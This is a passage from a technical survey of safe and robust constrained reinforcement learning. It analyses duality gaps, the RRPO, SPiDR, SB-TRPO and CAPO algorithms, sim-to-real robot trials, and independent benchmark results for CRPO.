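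This separation breaks the usual argument for Lagrangian methods. In an ordinary CMDP, reward and cost are linear in how often the policy takes each action in each state. For any two policies, a third has the average of their frequencies. The attainable pairs of cost and reward therefore form a convex set, which is why the constrained problem and its dual have the same optimal value. In a robust CMDP, a policy's frequencies depend on the model, and a policy that matches the average of two others under one model generally fails to match it under another.

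### A two-state counterexample

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, turned this suspicion into a counterexample with two states and two actions. The counterexample requires a minimum amount of time in one state, which is equivalent to the following cost budget on the other.

In state A, the agent receives a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1 at every step. In state B, both are zero, and the agent returns to A at the next step. One action in A always keeps the agent there. The other moves it to B with a probability that could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. With γ = 0.5, neither the total discounted reward nor the total discounted cost can exceed 2, and the limit on the cost is 1.9.

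Under any single model, reward and cost would be equal. In the robust problem, reward is worst when the leaving probability is 0.75, and cost is worst when it is 0.25. Let x be the probability that the policy picks the leaving action in A.

| x | Worst-case reward | Worst-case cost | Lagrangian at λ = 2.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.000 | 2.000 | 1.755 |
| 0.421 | 1.727 | 1.900 | 1.727 |
| 1 | 1.455 | 1.778 | 1.755 |

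The best policy within budget has x = 0.421 and a reward of 1.727. The dual problem has an optimal value of 1.755, reached at λ ≈ 2.45, so the duality gap is about 0.027. At that multiplier, the two extreme policies have the same Lagrangian value, and the best policy within budget has a lower one. At any other multiplier, one of the extreme policies has a strictly higher value than every other policy.

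The right mixture here, x = 0.421, is a local minimum of the Lagrangian when the multiplier is about 2.48, the value that makes the slope zero there, whereas in the earlier example with a risky and a safe action the right mixture tied for the maximum. Gradient ascent moves away from a minimum, so a plain primal-dual method cannot settle at this mixture. Switching can stay close to it, because cost steps raise x whenever the worst-case cost exceeds 1.9 and reward steps lower x otherwise.

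The example does not rule out all multiplier methods. Ma and colleagues note that a primal-dual algorithm may still converge globally despite a duality gap. A large enough quadratic penalty on the violation, as in augmented Lagrangian methods, would turn the low point into a peak. Another remedy is to randomize between policies before each episode. An agent that always picks the leaving action in an episode with probability 0.45, and otherwise never picks it, stays within budget and earns 1.755, exactly the dual value. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues proved strong duality for a version of the robust problem that allows such a draw among deterministic policies. The duality gap in this example is also small, at most about 0.027, or 1.6% of the reward, for any feasible budget.

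The paper's numbers need correcting. It requires a discounted total of 1 in state B, but no policy can guarantee more than 2/9. Its reported gap of 21/22 is also impossible, because it puts the dual value below the primal value. The general formulas are correct, and with a feasible requirement of 0.1 they give the values in the table, so the conclusion that strong duality can fail still holds.

### Rectified Robust Policy Optimization

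RRPO, the algorithm that Ma and colleagues propose, runs CRPO's switching test on worst-case estimates. It also keeps a record d_0 of the worst-case reward of the last policy it accepted. At each iteration:

- if a worst-case cost exceeds d_i + η, it takes a cost step on that cost;
- if every cost passes but the worst-case reward is more than η below d_0, it takes a reward step;
- otherwise, it saves the policy as its output and sets d_0 to that policy's worst-case reward.

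RRPO keeps the record so that it can return the best policy it has accepted, whereas CRPO returns a random one. As printed, the algorithm does not update the policy in the last case, so the same policy would pass again at the next iteration and learning would stop. The convergence proof assumes an update at every iteration, so a working version presumably takes a reward step there too. With that step, RRPO is CRPO with robust critics and a better rule for choosing its output.

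A robust critic has to estimate worst-case values from samples of a single nominal model. For some uncertainty sets there is a formula for the correction. If the next-state probabilities can shift by a vector of length at most β, the critic for reward learns from the target

r + γ [ V(s′) − β √( Σ_u ( V(u) − V̄ )² ) ],

where the sum is over all states u and V̄ is the average value. A cost critic adds the correction instead of subtracting it. With three states worth 10, 10 and 4 and β = 0.1, the correction is 0.1 × 4.9 = 0.49. This corresponds to moving about 8 percentage points of probability from the two good states to the bad one.

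The formula can be too pessimistic. If a move is deterministic in the nominal model, most next states have probability zero. The shift can make some of these probabilities negative, so the critic evaluates the policy under a model that could not exist.

### The theorem and its error floor

The guarantee for RRPO depends on the diameter c of the uncertainty set, which is the largest total variation distance between two of its models in any state and action. Total variation distance is the most that two models' probabilities for the same event can differ. For finitely many states and natural-gradient updates, Ma and colleagues prove that the reward gap is of order 1/√T + c. Worst-case costs exceed their budgets by at most the tolerance, which is of the same order. Reaching an error of ε therefore takes about ε^−2 updates, as in CRPO's non-robust theorem, but the error bound cannot fall below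 a level proportional to c. With the formula above for the critics, the total is about ε^−4 samples.

The floor comes from the step of the proof that links the reward gap to the gradient. The performance difference lemma is an equality in CRPO's proof but gives only an inequality in a robust problem. Its weights on states also depend on the current policy's worst model, which can change at every update. Replacing them with fixed weights adds an error proportional to c. The first version of the paper omitted this term, and Ma and colleagues added it after a discussion on OpenReview, a public peer-review site, revealed the omission.

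The term in the tolerance is 2ℓc/(1−γ)², where ℓ measures how strongly visit frequencies respond to a change of model. In the two-state example, c = 0.5 and the standard value of ℓ is γ/(1−γ) = 1, so the term equals 4. That is twice the largest possible total reward and about 150 times the duality gap that motivated the method. With γ = 0.99, as in the experiments, and ℓ set optimistically to 1, the term is smaller than the largest possible total reward only if c is below 0.005.

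The theorem also requires every policy to visit every state with at least some minimum probability under that policy's worst-case model. Starting each episode in a random state can ensure this in simulation.

The bound also does not show that RRPO is better than ordinary CRPO. Ma and colleagues say that an algorithm trained only on the nominal model should have a bound of the same form, because its loss from using the wrong model is also proportional to c. Evidence of any advantage for RRPO therefore has to come from the experiments.

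### Grid world, car and cheetah

In the main test, an agent crosses a 4 × 6 grid. The reward is 1 for reaching the target, −0.1 for an ordinary move and −1 for hitting an obstacle. Hitting an obstacle or the edge of the grid also incurs a cost of 1, and the expected discounted cost must stay below 0.2, which allows roughly one collision in five episodes. Every move works as intended during training, but the agent sometimes slips during testing.

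A short path runs close to the obstacles, and a longer one avoids them. Neither incurs a cost when nothing slips, so CRPO learned the short path. RRPO learned the longer one, which stays within the limit even under the worst slipping. This illustrates why the worst case matters, but CRPO had no information about slipping, so the result is evidence for robust critics but not for switching.

The Mountain Car test has the same design. An underpowered car must climb a hill without exceeding a speed of 0.06, and the worst case raises gravity from 0.0025 to 0.003. RRPO incurred much less cost than CRPO under the stronger gravity, and both reached the goal under nominal gravity.

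Two further tests, on the simulated HalfCheetah robot with a limit on energy use, give more evidence about switching itself. In the first, RRPO met the limit and earned more reward than a robust primal-dual method. A robust method without constraints earned the most but broke the limit. In the second, CRPO used the same robust critics as RRPO, but the reward of its output policy varied much more. Ma and colleagues attribute the extra variance to CRPO's random draw. The comparison with the primal-dual method is more interesting, but a single task is weak evidence, and that method's lower reward could be due to tuning as easily as to a duality gap.

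### Other routes to the robust problem

Kitamura and colleagues earlier avoided the duality gap with an epigraph method, which treats the target for the objective as an extra variable and finds it by binary search. According to Ma and colleagues, the epigraph method needs about ε^−4 updates but has no floor that depends on c. At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is 100 million updates, compared with 10,000 for RRPO. The RRPO figure is useful only if RRPO's floor is also below 0.01.

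*Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025) replaces the binary search with a fixed parameter. Its objective is the largest of several terms, and when a constraint is violated, the method focuses on reducing the violation, much as a switching method does. If the user does not know how far under the budget some policy can stay, the method reaches an error of ε in both reward and constraint after about ε^−4 updates. In a Cartpole test with neural networks, it was the only method to meet the constraint, and it also earned more reward than a robust version of CRPO. This result is some evidence against the idea that robust critics are enough to make switching safe.

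Researchers have also continued to develop Lagrangian methods for the robust problem. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves a regret bound for a Lagrangian method that uses softmax policies.

### A pessimistic cost for transfer to robots

Robot engineers usually handle model error with domain randomization. They train one policy in many simulators with randomly chosen physical parameters, such as friction or motor strength, and optimize its average performance. *SPiDR* (As, Qu et al., 2025) shows with a small example why a policy that stays within its cost budget on average across the simulators may be unsafe on the real system.

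An agent makes one choice and then remains in one of two states, one of which gives a reward and a cost of 1 at every step. In all the simulators, the first action leads to this state with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.5. In reality, the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.6. With γ = 0.9 and a budget of 5.4, the first action has a cost of exactly 5.4 in simulation and earns more reward, so domain randomization selects it, but its real cost is 6.3. Randomizing over more of these simulators would not help, because they all share the same error.

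As and colleagues prove that the real cost is at most the average simulated cost plus a term for the distance between simulated and real next states. That distance is unknown before deployment, so SPiDR estimates it from the disagreement between simulators. At each step it feeds the same state and action to n simulators and replaces the cost with

c̃(s,a) = c(s,a) + w · v(s,a),

where v is the variance of the predicted next states, added up over the components of the state, and w is a weight the user chooses. If four simulators predict forward speeds of 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0 and agree on everything else, v is 0.02. With w = 45, the step costs an extra 0.9. The policy therefore learns to avoid manoeuvres whose outcome is hard to predict, even if they cause no violation in any simulator.

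The safety theorem holds if the penalty is at least as large as the true modelling error. To justify basing the penalty on variance, As and colleagues assume that the real dynamics are close to the average simulator and that predictions always have some minimum spread. If every simulator made the same deterministic mistake, v and the penalty would both be zero.

SPiDR averages reward over simulators instead of taking the worst case. This takes much less computation than a full robust method, but it does not fully restore the convexity argument. A single stationary policy still has different visit frequencies in each simulator, so a duality gap remains possible.

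### CRPO with replayed data

SPiDR can pass the penalized cost to any constrained solver. As and colleagues mainly pair SPiDR with soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses past transitions from a replay buffer, and they enforce the budget with either CRPO or a primal-dual method.

Their version of CRPO trains a cost critic Q_c on replayed transitions. For each update it draws a batch of N stored states, samples a new action from the current policy in each, and computes

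Ĉ = (1/N) Σ_j Q_c( s_j, π(s_j) ).

If Ĉ exceeds the budget, the algorithm takes a policy step that lowers Ĉ. Otherwise it takes the usual SAC step, which raises the sum of reward and a bonus for randomness. CRPO's theorem does not cover this algorithm because it sets no tolerance, does not record which iterations took reward steps, and returns the final policy.

The test also measures a different quantity from the constraint. The original CRPO averages the critic over starting states only, whereas the SAC version averages it over stored states from throughout each episode. Suppose every episode lasts 100 steps and incurs a single cost of 1 at step 50. With γ = 0.99, the discounted cost from the start is 0.61, but the average over stored states is 0.40. If the cost comes at step 90 instead, the discounted cost is 0.40 and the average is 0.60. The test can therefore switch too late or too early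 even with a perfect critic, and noise adds further errors.

Old data can shift the test further. After a policy learns to avoid a dangerous region, the buffer still holds states from that region, and their high predicted costs can trigger cost steps that the current policy does not need.

### Simulated and hardware trials

In simulation, As and colleagues trained on six tasks and tested each policy under altered dynamics, with five random seeds. SPiDR met the constraint on all six tasks, while domain randomization and training on a single nominal model violated it on all six. The hardest case was a race car whose training simulators left out tyre forces that were present in the test. SPiDR was the only method to meet the constraint there, which is encouraging because the simulators shared a structural error. Widening the throttle range from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 did not make domain randomization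 safe on this task.

Penalizing disagreement added little training time. In a scaling test, SPiDR met the constraint on all three tasks with eight or more simulators per step, and using up to 32 made training only slightly longer. In another test, CRPO trained a policy to swing up a pole from 64 × 64 greyscale images, while the penalty used the simulator's full state. The policy met the constraint under altered dynamics, and training took about 33 minutes, compared with 30 without the penalty.

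The hardware trials used a remote-controlled race car and a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. The car's cost penalized leaving the arena and hitting obstacles, with larger penalties for faster collisions. The Go1 incurred a cost of 1 at each step in which any joint went beyond 75% of its limit. Each policy ran for five trials on the car or ten on the Go1. SPiDR met the constraint on both robots, whereas domain randomization met it in simulation but violated it by a wide margin on the real robots. SPiDR also earned more reward on the car, because the faster policies from domain randomization overshot the target. On the Go1, SPiDR completed every trial without falling. RAMU, an earlier robust method trained on a single nominal model, followed the commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest.

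The recommended procedure starts with a large value of the weight w and lowers it on the real robot until the measured cost is close to the budget. The first deployment can be safe without any real data, but only if the user's initial guess is high enough. The car was tested with weights of 0, 45, 55, 60 and 65, and 45 gave a policy that met the constraint and still reached the goal.

SPiDR's success comes mostly from its pessimistic cost. Setting w to zero reduces SPiDR to domain randomization, so comparing the two isolates the penalty's effect. SPiDR also worked on the Go1 when PPO replaced SAC, and on a simulated pole-balancing task with a third constrained solver, Sauté RL, which penalizes reward once an episode has used up its budget.

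The penalty also did better than a tighter budget. On the real car, As and colleagues trained policies without the penalty at budgets of 7.5 and 0. Both budgets reduced the real cost, but even 0 did not bring it within the limit, partly because the solver never found a policy that met that budget in simulation. A lower budget also makes the policy equally cautious everywhere, while the penalty concentrates caution where the simulators disagree.

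There is much less evidence for switching. The Go1 policies and those in the budget-tightening test on the car came from primal-dual solvers, and the paper does not identify the solver behind the main race-car results. CRPO's clearest success is the image-based task, which was run entirely in simulation. As and colleagues say that both solvers gave strong results and were easy to implement, but they do not compare CRPO with a primal-dual method on the same penalized cost.

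## Guaranteed cost reduction and look-ahead steps, 2025–2026

RRPO and SPiDR change the costs given to a switching rule, while SB-TRPO and CAPO change the conditions for using the reward gradient. SB-TRPO, meant for tasks where any cost is unacceptable, uses both gradients in every update and requires each update to reduce cost by a set fraction of the largest reduction possible in that update. Like CRPO, CAPO takes cost steps when cost exceeds the budget, but it checks each reward step before taking it.

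### Why switching stalls at a zero budget

A cost budget of 25 may be acceptable when the cost is motor wear, but not when it is collisions with people. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, therefore look for policies that never incur a cost. Because costs cannot be negative, this is a CMDP with a budget of zero. They object that when violations are frequent, CRPO and PCRPO update the policy almost entirely to reduce cost.

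A rough calculation supports them. Suppose CRPO has zero tolerance and tests each policy on 20 episodes, so that a single violation triggers a cost step. If 1% of episodes contain a violation, 18% of updates are cost steps. SB-TRPO itself ended training on one navigation task with violations in 32% of episodes. At that rate, only about one batch in 2,200 would be free of violations, and a run of 1,000 CRPO updates would probably contain no reward steps.

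Cost steps can also steer the policy away from the reward. In a counterexample from Wagner and colleagues, the agent must enter a second state to earn any reward, and there it can take a safe action or one that incurs a cost. The best policy always enters and then acts safely. But staying out also avoids the cost, so a cost step makes both entering and the unsafe action less likely. Wagner and colleagues prove that pure cost steps never raise the chance of entering. Ignoring discounting, we followed small natural-gradient cost steps from a policy that enters half the time and, once there, takes the unsafe action half the time. When the probability of the unsafe action is close to zero, the agent enters only a third of the time.

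A positive tolerance lets CRPO escape this trap. With η = 0.01 and exact costs, CRPO begins reward steps once the expected cost is below 0.01. The reward steps make entering more likely, while later cost steps mostly remove the remaining probability of the unsafe action. This works only if cost steps can bring the cost below the tolerance. According to Wagner and colleagues, learning required a violation level of about 17 on the hardest navigation tasks, about 10 on a task where a robot pushes a box, and well below 1 on circling and velocity tasks. A user would have to find a new tolerance for each task, and the larger values are hard to reconcile with a ban on collisions.

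### The SB-TRPO step

Safety-biased trust region policy optimization (SB-TRPO) computes two TRPO steps under the same KL limit. Δ_r is the step that raises reward most, to first order, and Δ_c is the step that lowers cost most. The update is a weighted average of the two:

Δ = (1 − μ) Δ_r + μ Δ_c.

Since both steps stay within the KL limit, in its usual quadratic approximation, so does their average.

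Let u = ∇J_1·Δ_r be the predicted change in cost from the full reward step, and let m = −∇J_1·Δ_c be the largest predicted reduction. The user chooses a safety bias β between 0 and 1, and SB-TRPO picks the smallest weight μ for which the predicted reduction is at least βm:

μ = max( 0, (u + βm) / (u + m) ).

For example, suppose the reward step would raise cost by 1, the cost step would lower it by 2, and β is 0.75. The update must lower cost by 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, which requires a weight of μ = 2.5/3 ≈ 0.83 on the cost step. If the reward step alone would lower cost by 1.5 or more, μ is zero and the update is a pure reward step.

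Before applying the update, the algorithm shortens it until the measured KL divergence is within the limit and the estimated cost is no higher than before. This check does not enforce the cost reduction of βm.

### When reward also rises

A short calculation from the formula for μ shows how the step treats reward. Let ψ be the angle between the reward gradient and the cost-reducing gradient, measured with the Fisher matrix, and let R be the predicted gain from a full reward step. Whenever μ is positive, the predicted cost falls by βm and the predicted reward changes by

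(1 − β + cos ψ) R.

A pure cost step would change reward by R cos ψ. SB-TRPO's change is always (1 − β)R higher, so with β = 0.75, reward rises when ψ is below about 104° and falls when ψ is above it.

In the example with the second state, SB-TRPO therefore also makes entering less likely at first. In our small-step calculation, the probability of entering falls to a minimum of about 0.43, then rises once the unsafe action's probability has dropped to about 0.10.

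PCRPO's blended step gives the two projected gradients equal weight, whatever the angle between the gradients. The table compares the two methods for gradients of equal length, with PCRPO's step scaled to the full KL limit. It shows changes as fractions of the largest possible gain in reward or reduction in cost.

| Angle ψ | SB-TRPO weight μ | SB-TRPO cost reduction | SB-TRPO reward change | PCRPO, cost reduction and reward gain |
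|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.87 each |
| 90° | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.71 each |
| 120° | 0.83 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.50 each |
| 150° | 0.87 | 0.75 | −0.62 | 0.26 each |

PCRPO never reduces reward inside its band, but its cost reduction disappears as the gradients become opposed. SB-TRPO keeps reducing cost even when reward falls, which is the right priority when the budget is zero. With a positive budget, it would keep reducing cost after the policy was within budget. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not directly support positive budgets.

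The weighted average also gives up more reward than necessary. At 90°, the best step with the same cost reduction and KL limit would gain 0.66R instead of 0.25R, and exact steps would increase reward at angles up to about 131°. Wagner and colleagues avoid the exact solution because they consider it numerically fragile for a large Fisher matrix. But the exact step just combines Δ_r and Δ_c differently, so finding it should take little more than a few extra inner products.

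### What the theorems cover

The first theorem concerns an idealized update that picks the highest-reward policy among those that stay within the KL limit and achieve the required share of the possible cost reduction. With finitely many states and actions, the cost converges to the lowest achievable value from any starting policy. If β is below 1, the reward also converges to the best achievable at that cost. The proof mixes the current policy's visit frequencies with those of the best lowest-cost policy. If the weight on the latter is small enough, the mixture stays within the KL limit and has a higher reward, so the reward cannot converge to a lower value. With β = 1, the update becomes CPO's, and the example with the second state shows that the reward result can fail.

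This theorem applies to the policies the run converges to, whereas CRPO's guarantee applies to a randomly drawn policy. However, the theorem gives no convergence rate and requires knowing the exact reward and cost of every reachable policy.

Under the second theorem, which assumes exact gradients, a small enough multiple of the practical step lowers cost unless the cost gradient is zero, and also raises reward if the angle is at most 90°. Neither theorem covers a full-length step computed from sampled gradients.

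### Results with a zero cost limit

Wagner and colleagues tested SB-TRPO against ten baselines on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, all with a cost limit of zero. They used five seeds and trained for 20 million steps per run. They report the share of episodes without any violation and a "safe reward", which counts the return of any episode with a violation as zero. The table gives the safe reward first, then the share of safe episodes.

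| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | TRPO with a multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 7.5, 0.99 | 0.96, 0.99 | 11, 0.81 |
| Point Push | 0.33, 0.79 | −1.2, 0.77 | −0.49, 0.78 |
| Car Push | 0.38, 0.71 | −1.3, 0.93 | −0.19, 0.89 |
| Point Goal | 1.6, 0.68 | −1.3, 0.86 | 0.09, 0.79 |
| Car Goal | 1.4, 0.66 | −0.73, 0.82 | 0.23, 0.75 |
| Hopper Velocity | 860, 1.0 | 880, 1.0 | 72, 0.6 |
| Swimmer Velocity | 48, 0.98 | −3.8, 0.99 | 1.3, 0.33 |

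SB-TRPO combined safety and reward better than most baselines, but not on every task. On Hopper, FOCOPS, another constrained method, had a safe reward of 970 with every episode safe. On Swimmer, P3O scored 94 with 88% of episodes safe. SB-TRPO also failed to meet the hard constraint on the navigation tasks. On Point Goal, its average cost was 18, and about a third of its episodes contained a violation.

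The baselines do not include CRPO or PCRPO. Wagner and colleagues say that the code for these methods is not public, but OmniSafe includes OnCRPO. CPO is the closest substitute, because its recovery step lowers only the cost. On Car Circle, most of CPO's updates were at 90° or more to the reward gradient, while most of SB-TRPO's were at 60–70°. This supports the explanation that long stretches of cost steps block reward learning, although CRPO itself might have behaved differently.

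Part of SB-TRPO's lead probably comes from running the baselines at a cost limit of zero. With a limit of 15, a multiplier method called RCPO reached a safe reward of 1.0 on Point Goal with 71% of episodes safe, not far from SB-TRPO's 1.6 and 68%. Raising the limit did much more harm on easier tasks. On Car Circle, CPO's share of safe episodes fell from 99% to 54%, though its safe reward rose to 8.3.

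SB-TRPO also used 50 iterations to approximate each TRPO step, while the TRPO-based baselines used 15, and it estimated returns directly instead of learning a critic. When SB-TRPO used critics with the same β of 0.75, its safe reward on Point Goal rose to 5.0, but only 51% of episodes were safe. Raising β to 0.8 nearly restored the original balance. The best value of the safety bias β therefore depends on how the algorithm estimates returns, although one value worked across all seven tasks in the main test.

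### CAPO and the predicted change in cost

Liu, Mohit and Easwaran (2026), in *CAPO*, a short student abstract, argue that CRPO oscillates because it cannot recognize a reward step that will raise cost. Constraint-aware policy optimization (CAPO) takes a cost step when the cost is above the limit. Below the limit, it predicts how a reward step would change the cost, using a second-order Taylor expansion. It finds a conflict if

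∇J_1·g_r + ½ g_rᵀ H g_r > 0,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the cost. In that case, it multiplies the reward step by

k = min( 1, −2 ∇J_1·g_r / (g_rᵀ H g_r) ).

The second expression in the brackets is the multiple at which the predicted change in cost is zero.

Liu and colleagues describe this as a check on whether the step would violate the constraint, but the budget does not appear in the formula. The test treats a rise in cost from 5 to 6 as a conflict even when the limit is 25. It also ignores the learning rate, which shortens the actual step. A test of the budget would ask whether

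J_1 + α ∇J_1·g_r + ½ α² g_rᵀ H g_r > d.

The adjustment has a more serious problem. Three cases show how it depends on the slope ∇J_1·g_r and the curvature g_rᵀHg_r:

| Slope | Curvature | Predicted change | k | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 4 | +1 | 0.5 | a half-length reward step |
| 1 | 4 | +3 | −0.5 | a step that lowers reward |
| 1 | −1 | +0.5 | 1 | a full reward step, so cost rises |

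The formula works as intended only in the first case, where the gradients agree but the cost curves upward. When the gradients conflict, the slope is positive, so the algorithm either reverses the reward step or leaves it unchanged, and if the curvature is exactly zero, k is undefined. Conflict also causes chattering, so the adjustment fails in the situation it was meant to fix. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* targets the narrower case of conflict near an active constraint, where a rise in cost matters most.

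The experiment compares CAPO with one baseline, CPO, on one Safety Gym task in which a simple robot moves between goals. CAPO exceeded the cost limit of 25 less often than CPO, which stayed above it even after training had stabilized. CPO earned more reward throughout. The experiment did not include CRPO, so the results do not show that the look-ahead reduces CRPO's oscillation. Liu and colleagues attribute CAPO's lower reward to the constraint itself and hope to develop adaptive versions that restrict early reward progress less. Including the cost limit in the look-ahead test would be an obvious start, because early reward steps could then raise the cost as long as it stayed within the limit.

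### A look-ahead example of our own

The running example, which maximizes −½((x − 3)² + y²) with cost x, a budget of 1 and a step size of 0.1, shows what such a test could achieve. At (0.95, 1), the current cost is within budget, so CRPO with zero tolerance takes a full reward step to (1.155, 0.9) and exceeds the budget by 0.155.

With a look-ahead test, the algorithm predicts the cost of 1.155 before taking the step. Shortening the step to 24% of its length gives (1, 0.976), exactly at the budget. But no further reward step is permitted from there, so y never reaches its best value of 0. It works better to change the step's direction by removing only the excess movement in x. The step then ends at (1, 0.9), and later steps can continue along the budget boundary to the optimum. CPO does something similar with its linearized cost constraint.

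Prediction errors can undo the benefit. If the algorithm estimates the slope of the cost to be a fifth of its true value, it predicts a cost of 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.205 = 0.991. It then accepts the full step and overshoots by the same 0.155 as before.

An error in the estimated cost level has a more lasting effect. If the estimate is always 0.2 too low, the version that changes direction settles at a true cost of 1.2. Switching with exact costs also peaks at 1.2 in this example, but its cost steps keep bringing the cost back to 1. With the same error, switching would move between about 1.1 and 1.38, so the look-ahead still reduces the worst overshoot from 0.38 to 0.2. Prediction error may also explain why CPO stayed above the limit in the CAPO experiment even though each of its steps already included a first-order look-ahead. CAPO adds a curvature estimate, which could add error, and Liu and colleagues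 do not explain how they compute it.

### Independent tests of CRPO in 2026

Tomilin and colleagues report the most extensive independent results. In their benchmark, CRPO stayed within budget in 14 of 24 cases. They set its tolerance to zero, so it had no allowance above the cost limit of 25. Seven of its ten failures had an average cost between 25.0 and 26.3, a small excess that chattering around a single threshold can produce. The other three were all on Humanoid Velocity, where a simulated humanoid must walk under a speed limit. With a cutoff of 26.5, CRPO would have passed 21 cases, P3O 20, and PPO with a plain multiplier all 24.

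CRPO's rewards varied far more than its pass rate suggests. The table lists reward, then cost.

| Task and level | CRPO | PPO with a multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Point Circle, level 1 | 114.5, 24.7 | 89.9, 25.3 |
| Reacher, level 2 | 186.9, 23.0 | 66.6, 24.9 |
| Humanoid Velocity, level 3 | 2,846, 36.3 | 844, 14.5 |
| Walker Pathway, level 1 | 1,147, 7.3 | 8,974, 16.6 |

CRPO had the highest reward of any safe method on Point Circle, where a robot follows a circular path without leaving a permitted area, and on Reacher, where an arm reaches for a target between hazards. On Walker Pathway, where a two-legged robot must avoid stepping on hazards, CRPO earned about an eighth as much reward as the multiplier method.

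The Walker result is odd, because PPO without any constraint earned 8,262 there at an average cost of only 15. A CRPO run that stayed below 25 throughout would take only reward steps and should have done about as well. CRPO's test for choosing between reward and cost steps may have used cost per time step. Tomilin and colleagues give CRPO's tolerance per step, and their multiplier updates divide the budget by the maximum episode length, which gives 25/2,000 = 0.0125 per step here. A robot that falls after 100 steps with a total cost of 7 averages 0.07 per step. A test of that average would trigger cost steps even though the episode was far below the budget, and learning could stall as it does with a budget of zero. This could also explain CRPO's low rewards and low costs on Humanoid Height and Spider Lift, where a fall also ends the episode, but it does not fit the Humanoid Velocity result.

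CRPO might also have earned more reward with different settings. Tomilin and colleagues tried different settings for five other safe methods but not for CRPO. On Point Push, PPO with a multiplier earned a reward of 25 with a clipping range of 0.3 and 81 with a range of 0.1. They ran CRPO only at 0.3, where it earned 17.

Other 2026 work treats CRPO as one of several methods. *SHAPO* (2026) combines CRPO and several other safe methods with a sharpness-aware update, which favours policies that still perform well after small parameter changes. It concludes that the base method determines the balance between safety and reward, and that the update improves on each base method. *OmniPiano* (2026) includes OnCRPO in tests with simulated piano-playing hands, with cost budgets equal to 2% or 5% of the number of time steps in a song. It uses only three seeds per method. In Tomilin and colleagues' seed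 study, the 95% confidence interval with three seeds extended about 40% of the mean on either side.

Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with eleven methods in OmniSafe but left out OnCRPO. None of these four comparisons includes PCRPO, so they do not test whether its blended steps improve on plain switching.
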